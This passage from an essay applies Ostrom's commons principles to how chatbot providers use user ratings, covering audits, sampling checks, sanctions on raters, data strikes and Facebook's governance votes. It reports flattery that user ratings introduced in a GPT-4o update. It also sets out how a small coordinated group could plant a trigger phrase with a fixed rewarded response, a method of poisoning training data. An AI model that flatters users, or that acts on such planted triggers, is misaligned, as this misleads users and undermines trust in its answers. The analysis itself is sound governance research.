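This is a weak argument for letting providers choose what to disclose. The students were equals who could copy one another's restraint, unlike a provider and its contributors. The experiment also showed every player the group's true total after each round, so nobody could hide how much of the pool was gone. The closest equivalent for feedback would be to require verified figures on how much a provider takes overall and leave disclosure of the details voluntary. Voluntary disclosure might be more useful among providers, if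 those with good practices published them and others felt pressure to follow. The lying in the last version of the experiment is a reason to have somebody check what providers publish.

### Does monitoring transfer to feedback data?

A monitor has to be able to observe the condition of the resource, and outsiders can observe a shared model's behaviour reasonably well. Anyone with an account can ask the model a set of questions before and after an update and count how often it endorses a false belief. Such a test could reveal a change like the one in the GPT‑4o update, though not whether user ratings caused it.

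The condition of the feedback is harder to observe. Someone would have to take a sample of answers that users rated, have experts assess them carefully, and check whether the users' ratings agree with the experts' less than they did a year earlier. As in Brazil, the resource is partly out of sight. Only the provider has the records needed for this check, so monitors would need access to them.

The findings must also reach people who can act on them. *Satellite based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring in the Peruvian Amazon* describes how the Peruvian programme sent monitors monthly alerts of tree loss and paid them to investigate. Each community then decided whether to intervene directly or call in the state. Many environmental schemes do not connect monitoring to action in this way. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results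 of Locally Based Monitoring* describes reports that piled up in offices, largely unused and eaten by termites, and programmes that stopped when their funding ended.

Chatbot users who read a damning report could leave or opt out, but changing a filter would require action by the provider or, if the practice was unlawful, a regulator. A monitor with no way to get either to act would depend on bad publicity. Publicity can sway a company that wants to keep its customers, but it is unlikely to settle how much a thumbs-up should count.

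Monitoring of feedback data falls furthest short on accountability to contributors. A provider's testers and data reviewers may do careful work, but they answer to the provider, much as Uganda's earlier forest patrols answered to outsiders. Eisenbarth and colleagues argue that the essential part of Ostrom's monitoring principle is involving the community and answering to it. An outside auditor wouldn't meet that standard if the provider chose the auditor, set the questions and could end the contract after an unwelcome finding.

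Monitors may not need to be completely independent, however. In Liberia, the chiefs nominated the monitors, and 64% of the monitors came from households with a current or former community leader. Chiefs still felt more scrutiny, perhaps because the monitors had to present their findings in front of everybody. In a feedback audit, requiring the auditor to report to contributors might matter as much as who pays the auditor.

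### What a monitor would need to see

Checking the provider's use of feedback requires at least four kinds of information.

| Information | What a monitor could learn from it | What providers generally publish |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Whose feedback the provider discards, and on what grounds | Little detail |
| Weights | How much user approval counts against accuracy or safety | Some types of signal, rarely the numbers |
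| Share of the training signal by source | How far users, paid annotators and AI judges each shape the model | Whether the data includes user interactions, seldom how much they matter |
| Behaviour before and after an update | Whether the model became more flattering, less accurate or worse for some groups | Test results that the provider selects |

A monitor who sees only the weights a provider gives to different scores can misjudge how much influence each score has. Suppose the provider gives a heart score a weight of 0.1 and a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7, as Han and colleagues did in one run. If two answers differ by one point on helpfulness and ten points on hearts, helpfulness contributes 0.7 to the gap between their combined scores and hearts contribute 1, so hearts have more influence despite their smaller weight. The monitor therefore needs to know how much the scores vary as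 well as the weights, or to compare the model with a copy the provider trains without the users' ratings.

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to examine public documents on the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families, covering about three years up to September 2025. The documents mostly explained how developers collected people's preferences and used the data in training, but gave little detail on how developers selected prompts or filtered the data. They often left unclear who had chosen the training goals, and rarely explained which goal took priority when two conflicted. Chalkidis also found that recent documents disclosed less about how companies collect human feedback.

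The survey covers what companies publish, so a developer with careful internal records could still score badly. It also deals largely with paid annotators, whose work companies have described more fully than how they use live ratings. OpenAI's account of the GPT‑4o update was unusually informative about thumbs ratings, but the company wrote it after the update had gone wrong and didn't say how heavily it had weighted them. The summaries of training data that the EU requires don't supply the missing information.

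### Checking opt-outs with a sample

Some checks are cheaper than they sound. Suppose a provider promises not to train on conversations from people who have opted out, but 1% of its training records come from them anyway. An auditor who picks one record at random has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it in n independent picks is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one improper record is

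1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 records, this comes to just over 95%. The figure is almost the same whether the dataset contains a million records or a billion. Detecting rarer violations requires larger samples.

| Share of records from people who opted out | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the auditor finds none in 299 records, the true share is probably below 1%. But it could still be 0.5%, which would be 500,000 conversations in a dataset of 100 million.

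The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the sample. A provider that chose the 299 records itself could leave out the bad ones. A provider could also hand over an incomplete list of its training data, so the auditor would need to compare the list with logs from the training run.

The auditor must also recognise an improper record. If the auditor spots only half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 299 falls from 95% to about 78%, and it takes 598 records to get back to 95%. This could be a serious difficulty in practice. Anthropic, for instance, separates rated conversations from users' IDs, which makes it harder to look up whether a user had opted out. The provider could solve this by attaching a code to each conversation at collection that records the user's setting and whether an exception applied, such as the one for rated answers.

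Sampling is less useful for larger questions about how providers use feedback. An auditor could confirm that every record came from a willing contributor without learning whether the provider gave thumbs-up ratings too much weight.

### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Audits could reduce privacy by letting more people read users' conversations, but much of the work doesn't require reading any. Filter rules, weights and totals by source contain no messages, and the opt-out check needs only the code attached to each record. Auditors do need to read some complaints to find out whether a filter throws away valid ones. They could do this on the provider's own systems, using conversations from people who had agreed to it. This would protect privacy but could make the findings less accurate, since people who agree may have different complaints from those who refuse.

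Companies also reasonably fear handing their methods to competitors. A good set of filters and weights takes many expensive training runs to find, and a rival could copy it in an afternoon. Confidential audits are the usual answer. Financial auditors see a company's private accounts and publish an opinion on them. A feedback auditor could likewise inspect the exact weights and publish only whether the provider had kept its promises.

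Confidentiality, however, removes part of what the field experiments tested, because every programme told residents what the monitors had found. Christensen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the patrols from that of the public meetings, so the trials offer no evidence that monitoring works when the findings stay private. A compromise would be to publish rough figures, such as that user ratings accounted for between 5% and 15% of the reward signal. Contributors could argue about such a range, and it would be of limited use to a competitor.

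Gaming is the hardest of these objections to answer. Someone who knew how Cai and Li's filter worked could appear attentive by voting for the stronger model's answer on easy questions, then vote strategically on the few questions they cared about. A provider could explain what its filters are for and how often they discard good feedback, but keep secret which comparisons it uses to test people. The auditor would see the secret comparisons as well, and could check that the tests didn't unfairly exclude particular groups.

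Providers can also game an audit by tuning a model to the auditor's questions. The auditor can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and never asking the same question twice. To compare a model before and after an update, the auditor could write 2,000 questions, then ask a random half before the update and the rest afterwards. The provider would have had no chance to prepare for the second half. The two halves should be about equally difficult, so a large change in the results would suggest that the model had changed.

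## Graduated sanctions for contributors and providers

Ostrom's fifth principle is that penalties should start small and rise. In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the penalty depends on the "seriousness and context of the offense" and is imposed by other users, by officials accountable to them, or by both. A provider could easily apply graduated penalties to dishonest raters, such as users a filter catches voting strategically. Contributors, however, have few means of penalising a provider, even when an auditor finds that it trained on conversations it had promised to leave out.

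### Why start with a small penalty?

Ostrom thought the most important feature of graduated sanctions was that they are forgiving at first, as De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) recount in *Taking sanctioning seriously*. Some game theorists, by contrast, used to think that people could protect a shared resource only by threatening to ruin it. If one herder overgrazed the pasture, all the others would overgraze it in return, and fear of this would keep everyone in line. But under such a threat, a single mistake would destroy the pasture.

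A small first penalty allows for honest mistakes. A farmer who takes water on the wrong day may have misread the rota or faced an emergency, and a heavy fine could cause lasting resentment. A light fine still shows the farmer and the neighbours that somebody is checking, and the farmer stays in the scheme and keeps helping to maintain the canal. Heavier penalties are for people who keep breaking the rules.

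*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) describes how successful groups also give a warning before any penalty, change rules that turn out to be unreasonable, and hold hearings at which both the enforcers and the accused explain themselves. People who have had a hearing are thought to be less likely to seek revenge.

### Fines in 24 European commons

In 1621 the commoners of Exel, in the Netherlands, agreed to count everyone's sheep once a year. An owner with too many paid 6 stuivers for each extra sheep the first time, paid double the second time, and faced a further penalty the third time. In Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for collecting manure was 2 guilders for the first offence, 6 for the second, and 12 for each one after that. People in Coevorden who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, then another if they hadn't branded them within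 eight days, and finally lost the animals.

These examples were unusual, though they seem to fit Ostrom's principle perfectly. De Moor and colleagues coded the surviving rules of 24 commons, some of which lasted more than six hundred years.

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average recorded lifespan in years | 332 | 242 | 154 |
| Rules that carried a penalty | 42% | 45% | 79% |
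| Graduated penalties (as a ratio) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender (as a ratio) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no written penalty. This is surprising because *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that researchers unanimously agree that shared resources need an effective sanction system. Spanish commoners seldom raised penalties for repeat offenders, but they often varied them in other ways, such as by charging more for offences at night.

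De Moor and colleagues think the difference lies in who made the rules. Dutch commoners usually set them at annual meetings and checked on one another, and Spanish villagers took part through the village council. English rules came under the local manor court, where commoners had less control. People who had helped make a rule may have needed less threat of punishment to follow it. Over time, penalties became less common in new Dutch rules and more common in English ones, until almost every English rule had one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three countries that differed in many other ways. For example, English manor courts also dealt with trade and some crimes, and may have attached penalties to rules out of habit.

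We can't tell from this study whether graduated sanctions help a commons survive, because De Moor and colleagues deliberately chose long-lived commons and had no failed ones to compare them with. They set a minimum of 180 years, although the English average is below that. The results do suggest that a commons can last for centuries without graduated penalties in its written rules. Practice may have differed from those rules, since a warden who let a neighbour off with a quiet word would have left no trace in the archives. The review by Cox and colleagues, which supported Ostrom's principles, did include communities that failed.

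De Moor and colleagues also conclude that Dutch commoners reserved graduated penalties mainly for immediate threats to the resource. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because in Coevorden, which used graduated penalties most, only 25 of the 99 concerned such threats: unbranded horses, unburied carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches.

### Graduated and strict penalties in experiments

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) is the most direct laboratory test of graduated sanctions. Participants shared a resource under either strict penalties or penalties that grew with a person's record of taking too much. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The results also partly supported the idea that penalties work better when participants choose them than when researchers impose them.

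*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) reports a computer simulation in which strict punishment did better than graduated punishment under some conditions. The 2,500 simulated players contributed to a common fund in groups of four and could pay to punish those who gave too little. Strict punishers imposed the full penalty on anyone who contributed less than a set amount, while graduated punishers reduced the penalty as the contribution rose. Graduated penalties therefore depended on how serious an offence was, not on how often someone had committed it. Players with low scores tended to die and were replaced by copies of other players.

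Strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when players always met the same neighbours, because a punisher could keep pressing the same few people until they contributed more. Graduated punishment did better when players met strangers each time, because strict punishers repeatedly bore the full burden of disciplining people they might never see again.

Graduated penalties had an advantage among strangers in the simulation because they saved the punisher money. Chatbot users are mostly strangers, but a provider spends almost nothing to discard one more person's ratings, so leniency towards raters needs a different justification, such as the risk of punishing honest people.

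In another simulation, by Zosh, a planner searched for the best fines. Graduated fines emerged only when the planner could not redistribute the money and the simulated users based their decisions on similarity between situations. When the planner could redistribute the money, very harsh fines emerged, presumably because a fine that returns to the group costs it nothing overall. Users who voted for representatives managed the resource fairly well without graduated fines. Discarding somebody's ratings is like a fine that nobody receives, and if the ratings were honest, everyone loses the information in them.

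### Penalties that people voted for

Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016), in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, tested whether a penalty works differently when people have chosen to have one. Three players each received 70 points a round and either kept them or put them in a group account. Contributing left a player 28 points worse off, after counting that player's share of the return, but if all three contributed, each ended up with 126. A fourth person could take up to 27 points from anyone who didn't contribute, slightly less than the player gained by keeping the points.

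The experiment compared groups in which most players had voted for a punisher. In some groups the vote took effect, and in others the experimenters imposed the punisher regardless of the vote. Imposed punishers set penalties averaging 40.2% of the maximum, or about 11 points. Punishers put in place by the vote set penalties averaging 14.4%, or about 4 points, but each point raised contributions more.

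So a penalty of 4 points had some effect against a temptation of 28, which fits Ostrom's view that a penalty can work without outweighing the gain from the offence. But voting did not make groups better off overall. The groups that voted began with higher contributions, but groups with an imposed punisher later overtook them under the harsher penalties.

Groups may need help designing good penalties. DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students manage a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began with no means of enforcement, some could talk and fine one another, and some could fine but not talk, which invited abuse. Half the groups then received guidance that prompted them to discuss whether and why to use penalties. Among groups that had been through a failed system, those without guidance tended to give up on enforcement or build a cruder version of it. Those with guidance learned to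 coordinate their penalties and show restraint, and they cooperated better.

### When punishment does harm

Penalties can also enforce a bad rule. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, gave groups of four a common fund that returned only 80 cents to the group for every dollar contributed, so it was best to contribute nothing. Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round. When they could fine one another, they contributed 3.4, and the group earned less. In a second experiment, more than half of the participants thought others would consider it very inappropriate to contribute nothing. People were enforcing what they took to be a norm of fairness.

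If users could penalise one another's ratings and most of them liked flattering answers, they might vote down a person who consistently marks flattery as bad, even though that person's ratings may be the most useful ones the provider has.

Another shortcut is to punish a whole group for one member's offence, which gives members a reason to police each other. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested this on 108 people in groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens a round and could invest any number of them in a joint project. A computer checked the contributions in a third of rounds, on average, and took 7 tokens from anyone who had given 10 or fewer. Under the collective rule, it took 7 from all three members if any of them had given that little.

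| | Only offenders pay | Whole group pays |
|---|---|---|
| Players cannot fine one another | 8.20 tokens | 8.06 tokens |
| Players can fine one another | 11.35 tokens | 10.03 tokens |

Collective punishment reduced contributions when players could fine one another and had no effect when they could not. Most participants thought it unfair. A heavier collective fine might give a different result, because investing 11 tokens cost a player 5.5 after the return, while the expected fine for falling short was only about 2.3. When peer fines were available, men contributed more under the collective rule and women contributed less, but the experiment was small and comparing men and women was not its main purpose.

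A provider that finds fifty manipulators at one company or in one country may want to discard every rating from there. Chapkovski's results suggest that this would not make the other users there police each other, and chatbot users rarely know who else is rating.

The cost of maintaining an enforcement system matters too. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let groups of five choose between fining free riders themselves and paying in advance for a "police" fund that would do it. Once the fund also fined players who hadn't paid into it, most players supported it in 87.5% of the final rounds. Average earnings fell because everyone kept paying for the police when there was nobody to punish. The researchers deliberately made the fund expensive to test whether people would choose stability over profit, so the size of the loss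 doesn't carry over to other settings. A system for policing ratings would still have running costs even if every rater were honest, and it would make mistakes.

### A ladder for contributors

In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, one user's ratings changed a small model's outputs for all users, so a provider has good reason to act against manipulation. Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions might apply to contributors as follows.

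| Step | What happens to the ratings | What happens to the person | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The provider holds them back until it has heard from the person | Learns what looked odd and can explain | First suspicion |
| Lower weight | They count for less, perhaps half | Can go on rating | Further suspicion without a good explanation |
| Exclusion of ratings | None of them count | Can still use the chatbot | Proven manipulation |
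| Loss of the account | None of them count | Can't use the chatbot | Large-scale fraud, such as running hundreds of fake accounts |

A filter like Cai and Li's uses exclusion as the first sanction, and the user may not be told. This keeps bad ratings out of training, but without a notice, careless users have no prompt to take more care, and users who were wrongly excluded don't know there is anything to complain about. However, notices also give manipulators a hint about how the detector works, so they should describe only a general pattern, such as ratings that are almost always the opposite of other people's.

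Reducing the weight of a user's ratings or excluding them barely punishes ordinary users, who gain almost nothing from leaving a rating and so lose almost nothing when it stops counting. Manipulators lose more, because they left ratings to influence the model. Closing an account is much harsher, since the person can lose years of saved conversations and a tool they need for work. That is hard to justify when excluding their ratings already protects the model.

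Fake accounts are the main weakness of a lenient first step. The sheep owner in Exel could not come back the next day as a stranger, but a manipulator can open 1,000 accounts and collect 1,000 first warnings. Holding back an account's ratings while a notice is outstanding would limit the damage. The provider could also give new accounts little weight until they had built up a record, though it would then hear less from newcomers. Checking everyone's identity would work better still, but many people would object to giving a chatbot company their passport to rate a response.

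### How many innocent people would a detector flag?

Suppose 1,000,000 people rate answers and 1% of them are manipulators. A detector that catches 90% of manipulators and wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 manipulators and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest raters. About 85% of the 58,500 people it flags would be honest.

Waiting for repeated flags helps a great deal if each check is independent of the others.

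| Flags required | Manipulators flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| Two | 8,100 | 2,475 | 23% |
| Three | 7,290 | 124 | 2% |

Mistaken flags are a strong argument for graduated sanctions. One flag justifies little more than a polite notice, because a provider that excluded people after one flag would lose almost 50,000 honest raters to stop 9,000 manipulators. Requiring three flags before exclusion would let 2,710 manipulators through instead of 1,000, but it would spare nearly all the honest raters.

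The checks probably wouldn't be independent, because the detector flags unusual behaviour and some honest people behave unusually every time. Someone writing in a second language may phrase complaints in ways the detector has rarely seen. A pharmacist may keep marking down confident medical answers that other users like. If the detector wrongly flags the pharmacist in March, it will probably do so again in April for the same reason.

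Suppose that 20,000 of the honest raters are like this and that the detector flags each of them 80% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, it must then flag the other 970,000 about 3.5% of the time. The first check still flags 49,500 honest people, but after three checks, about 10,280 honest people have three flags, compared with 124 in the table. Since 7,290 manipulators also have three flags, 59% of the people facing the heaviest penalty are innocent, and nearly all of those belong to the unusual group.

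The provider would see the same 5% error rate in both cases, so it would need to test separately how often the detector flags honest people in different groups, for example by checking a sample of flagged accounts by hand. Excluding honest people who are wrongly flagged would also harm the model, which would learn less from the users it already serves worst.

A second check is much more informative if it uses different evidence. The first might look at voting patterns, and the second at whether the accounts share a payment card or were opened within the same minute. A person should read a user's explanation before excluding them. At ten minutes a case, reviewing everyone with one flag would take 9,750 hours, while reviewing only those with two independent flags would take about 1,760. Raalterwoold's rule of 1806 raised the fine for a second proven offence, but a flag is only a suspicion,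 and even three flags with the same cause do not prove an offence.

### What can contributors do to the provider?

Opting out of training, the obvious response for a dissatisfied contributor, is too weak to work as a penalty. One opt-out among hundreds of millions of users has no noticeable effect, and it is the same whether the provider has broken a promise once or ten times.

People can have more effect by acting together. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines *data strikes* as campaigns in which people withhold or delete data to leave an organisation with less to train on. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) compares them to a boycott and notes that they can also draw public attention to a wider campaign. Chatbot users give up very little by joining, since they can opt out and keep using the chatbot, whereas workers on strike lose their wages.

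A strike by a random tenth of users would probably do little harm to a company with more ratings than it needs. *Data Leverage* suggests recruiting the heaviest users, who have a disproportionate influence on many systems, or targeting one part of a service. People could withhold their ratings of films in one genre, for instance, so that only those recommendations get worse. Nurses who stopped rating medical answers might be hard to replace.

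When strikers delete old data, a model already trained on it does not change. The deletion has an effect only if the company later retrains the model without the data or has to delete the model. *Data Leverage* gives an example from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Changing the data instead of withholding it

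Users can also coordinate what they put into the data, which researchers call *algorithmic collective action*. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formalising the term. One tactic is to plant a signal, such as an unusual phrase, and always reward the same kind of response to it.

A rough calculation shows how small such a group can be. Let α be the group's share of the training conversations and let ξ be the share of everyone else's conversations that contain the phrase. If the model learns whatever most examples with the phrase have in common, the group succeeds when

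α > (1 − α)ξ

If the phrase appears in one in 10,000 other conversations, the group needs to supply only about one in 10,000 of the total, or roughly 100 people out of 1,000,000 if everyone contributes equally. If the group wants to change how the model behaves in all conversations, ξ is 1 and the group needs to supply more than half of the total. Real thresholds depend on how the provider filters data and trains the model, but this difference explains why a small group can plant an odd response to a rare phrase and yet is unlikely to make a chatbot less flattering in general.

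Coordination matters as much as numbers. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group can do worse than a group half its size if its members are four times as erratic in following the plan. This puts a loose online campaign at a disadvantage compared with a professional association that can tell its members exactly what to do.

Groups with different aims can also interfere with one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), two groups could each change a language model's predictions almost 100% of the time when acting alone, but nearly 25% of the time when acting at the same time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues derived limits on what each of several groups can achieve in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026). A group can calculate these limits with only partial knowledge of the others'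 size and plans. The researchers checked the limits on classifiers trained on artificial data and US census data. Most of this research concerns classifiers and recommender systems, so its results may not hold for chatbots trained on ratings.

People can also free ride on a campaign that others organise. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* cites Ostrom's observation that small, similar groups overcome such problems more easily when they can sanction their members. A popular chatbot has many users who differ widely, and they can't sanction anyone.

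The provider's own penalties are perhaps a bigger obstacle. Hundreds of accounts rewarding the same odd response look like a manipulation campaign, and in a sense they are one. The graduated sanctions for contributors would entitle the provider to treat these accounts as dishonest, and it could exclude their ratings before they had any effect. Opting out avoids this problem because the provider has already agreed to allow it.

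### Leaving, and regulators' fines

Some users stop using a service altogether. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* calls this *protest non-use* and reports that many people have left platforms over privacy and surveillance. If enough paying customers leave, the provider loses revenue as well as data. But leaving is close to all or nothing for each person, and the provider may not know whether they left because of how it used ratings, the price or a better competitor.

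Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can warn a company, reprimand it, order it to change how it processes personal data, ban the processing, and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They must take earlier breaches into account when they set a fine, but they don't have to start with the mildest penalty. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI restored ChatGPT there about a month later, after making changes that included a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

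The FTC's powers come closer to Ostrom's graduated sanctions in one respect. For many unfair or deceptive practices, it can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy, which became final in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Seven years is slow for a second step. Deleting a trained model, on the other hand, is about as severe as a penalty for misusing data can be.

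| Sanction on the provider | Can it start small? | Does it rise with repeated offences? | Is it graduated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opt-out | Yes, but the provider won't notice | No | No |
| Data strike | Yes, for example with one topic for one month | Only if organisers can recruit more people | It could be |
| Leaving the service | Only if people leave gradually | Perhaps, as more people lose patience | Only loosely |
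| Regulator's penalties | Yes, with a warning | Usually | Yes, for breaches of the law |

Only regulators can impose graduated sanctions on providers, and only when a provider breaks the law. Giving thumbs-up ratings too much weight, for example, is not in itself illegal. Regulators also answer to governments and courts rather than to contributors, so they meet only part of Ostrom's principle.

A provider could agree to graduated sanctions against itself in a contract with an outside body that represents contributors. The first confirmed breach of a promise about feedback might lead to a private notice with a deadline for correcting it, and the second to a public report. A third could require the provider to stop training on ratings for three months, and any later breach could require it to retrain the model without the disputed data. Few providers would accept this without pressure from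 customers or a legislature.

The Dutch commoners expected more of people in positions of trust. In 1704 Raalterwoold set a fine of two gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting turf on protected marshland, and a sworn official who failed to report an offence had to pay four times as much.

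## User participation in making the rules

Chatbot users have no equivalent of the annual meetings at which Dutch commoners made their own rules. Companies often invite users to participate, but that can mean anything from clicking a button to casting a binding vote.

### Data, advice and power

In Namibia's Mashi Conservancy, where residents manage the local wildlife, women sell crafts and join in other activities but have little say in management decisions. People who rate a chatbot's answers also contribute without having a say in the rules.

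Consultation gives users a little more influence. A provider might ask 1,000 users whether flattery should lower an answer's score, read the replies and then decide for itself. Users have power over the rules only if their decision obliges the provider to act, for example to halve the weight of thumbs ratings. Ostrom's principle of collective choice requires this kind of power.

Frey, Keegan and Krafft argue in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) that software designers have largely ignored the "constitutional layer" of online communities, the rules about who may change the other rules and how. They also explain why many companies stop at consultation. A suggestion box or a non-binding poll may be enough for a company that wants participation only because people comply more readily with rules that seem legitimate.

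### Handing over forests and water

*Citizen engagement in public services in low‐ and middle‐income countries* (Waddington, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 2019) reviewed evaluations of 35 programmes in 20 countries. Most of the programmes gave people information, collected their feedback or let them help plan local services. Seven went further and gave local groups part of the management of a forest, a water supply or wildlife, though the government kept some powers. These seven come closest to collective choice, and on average they had the following effects.

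| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Studies | Average case moves from the 50th percentile to the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income or spending | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 3 | 53rd |
| Crop yields | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 2 | 59th |
| Payments towards managing the resource | 0.46 (0.06 to 0.86) | 2 | 68th |

(A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, which lets reviewers combine studies that used different units. The last column assumes that results follow a bell curve.)

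Waddington and colleagues found this evidence less convincing than that on the other kinds of programme, because nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, mostly due to their design. Only one was a randomised trial, and it was not one of the two studies of crop yields. Farmers who formed a water users' association may already have been better organised than their neighbours, and might have had better harvests without it.

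Across all 35 programmes, engagement, such as going to meetings, rose by 0.23 standard deviations, while access to services and their quality rose by 0.10. The reviewers found no reliable change in what service providers did, including their spending and their staff's motivation. Results were better for services such as clinics, where people meet the staff, than for services such as roads. A chatbot is more like a road in this respect, since people can use it every day without meeting anyone who trains it.

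Some programmes for managing natural resources gave communities new duties without the promised benefits because local officials kept control. A provider could do the same by recruiting volunteers to sort thousands of complaints while its staff still decided which ones to use.

### Why people take part

*Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources* (Imbo, Wehn and Irvine, 2026) reviews 61 articles about 143 sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Benefits mattered a great deal to participation. In Namibia's Torra Conservancy, 70% of people surveyed said they had not supported conservation until it brought them direct benefits such as cash and game meat. Yet members of another Namibian conservancy, Mayuni, stayed committed when the money was less than they had hoped, largely because they valued taking part in community affairs.

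Scarcity can also motivate people to take part. Residents near Tanzania's Ambangulu Forest took part because they worried about its decline. On the Tanzanian islands of Unguja and Pemba, by contrast, some people broke fishing rules because they believed the sea had recovered.

Communities and officials on those islands had made the rules together, and most people cooperated. At Mnazi Bay on the mainland, where communities had little say, resistance to the fishing rules was stronger. This supports Ostrom's view that people are more willing to follow rules they helped make, though the places may have differed in other ways.

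Taking part can mean paying membership fees, giving up time and losing access to land, and these burdens fall hardest on poor households. Some people near Madagascar's Mangabe Forest did not know who could get involved or how, much as some ChatGPT users did not know they could leave feedback. Imbo and colleagues collected the reasons that case studies gave for participation but did not estimate how much each one matters. Half of the articles they reviewed were about wildlife, which can trample crops and bring in tourists, so the balance of burdens and benefits is very different from the one a chatbot user faces.

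### Paying for a meeting

*Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* (Hoffmann, Villamayor-Tomas and Lopez, 2023) describes a game played in groups of five by 100 water users in Colombia's Coello watershed. Each player had 20 tokens a round. A token spent on taking water earned the player 2 units but removed 3 from a pool that the group shared equally at the end of the round. A token spent on something else earned 1 unit. After bearing a fifth of the damage, a player gained 1.4 units from each token spent on water, more than the 1 unit it would have earned otherwise, but the group as a whole lost 1 unit.

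Players could not talk for the first ten rounds. In the next ten, they could pay for a three-minute meeting before each decision. Half of the groups could hold a public meeting. If the five members together contributed at least 100 units, all of them attended, including any who had paid nothing. In the other groups, each person could pay 20 units to attend a members-only meeting with anyone else who had paid.

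| | Public meetings | Members-only meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid, in units | 2,267 | 1,360 |
| Meetings held, out of 100 possible | 8 | 17 |
| People at each meeting | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Share of statements that were proposals | 33% | 8% |
| Share of statements that were off topic | 12% | 30% |

People paid two-thirds more towards public meetings than towards members-only ones, and those who attended public meetings spent more of the time working out what the group should do. But eight meetings required only 800 units, and the other 1,467 were wasted because nobody got a refund when the group missed the target or exceeded it. Members-only meetings took place more often but never included a whole group.

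The experiment provides little evidence about whether the meetings protected the water. The amount taken fell significantly in four of the ten groups under each arrangement, but three of those eight groups had never met. Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate more when they can talk for free.

These results suggest that a provider should not rely on a forum of volunteers. Enthusiasts would probably meet often without hearing from most of the people their decisions affect. A meeting for everyone is more useful but hard to fund from voluntary contributions, so the provider or a public body should pay for it.

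### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms in a way that let it keep using people's information after they left, and users protested. Facebook (2009) then announced that users would vote on its governing documents, and that the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. The company would still make the decisions about its products.

After the first vote, Facebook put a proposal to a vote only if it attracted 7,000 comments. Two of the next eleven proposals did, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?* by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos. The results of all three votes come from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

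| Vote | People who voted | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones, which ended the votes |

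To win Facebook's December 2012 vote, opponents needed about 318 million people to vote, roughly 475 times as many as did. The turnout threshold also gave people who agreed with Facebook a reason not to vote, since the company was free to adopt its own proposal if turnout was low.

Schrage, a vice president of Facebook, pointed out that the company had told people about the final vote by email and in their news feeds. But some users complained that the message had gone to a spam folder or that they had found it only after the vote. Engelmann and colleagues also criticise Facebook for shortening the comment period, sometimes from thirty days to seven, and for making people accept or reject a whole document at once. Better publicity would surely have raised turnout, but no plausible campaign would have raised it 475-fold.

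Facebook justified ending the votes in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), where Schrage argued that the 7,000-comment rule encouraged quantity over quality. This was partly true, because the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had set up a website that gave people a ready-made comment to paste. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012), Schrage had also pointed out that the company now answered to regulators and had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million.

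Comments may have achieved more than votes. By Facebook's count, 150,000 comments had led to dozens of substantive changes by June 2012, but Engelmann and colleagues think comments had little or no influence on decisions. Either way, Facebook was only consulting users, because it chose which comments to act on.

### Consultations on how AI should behave

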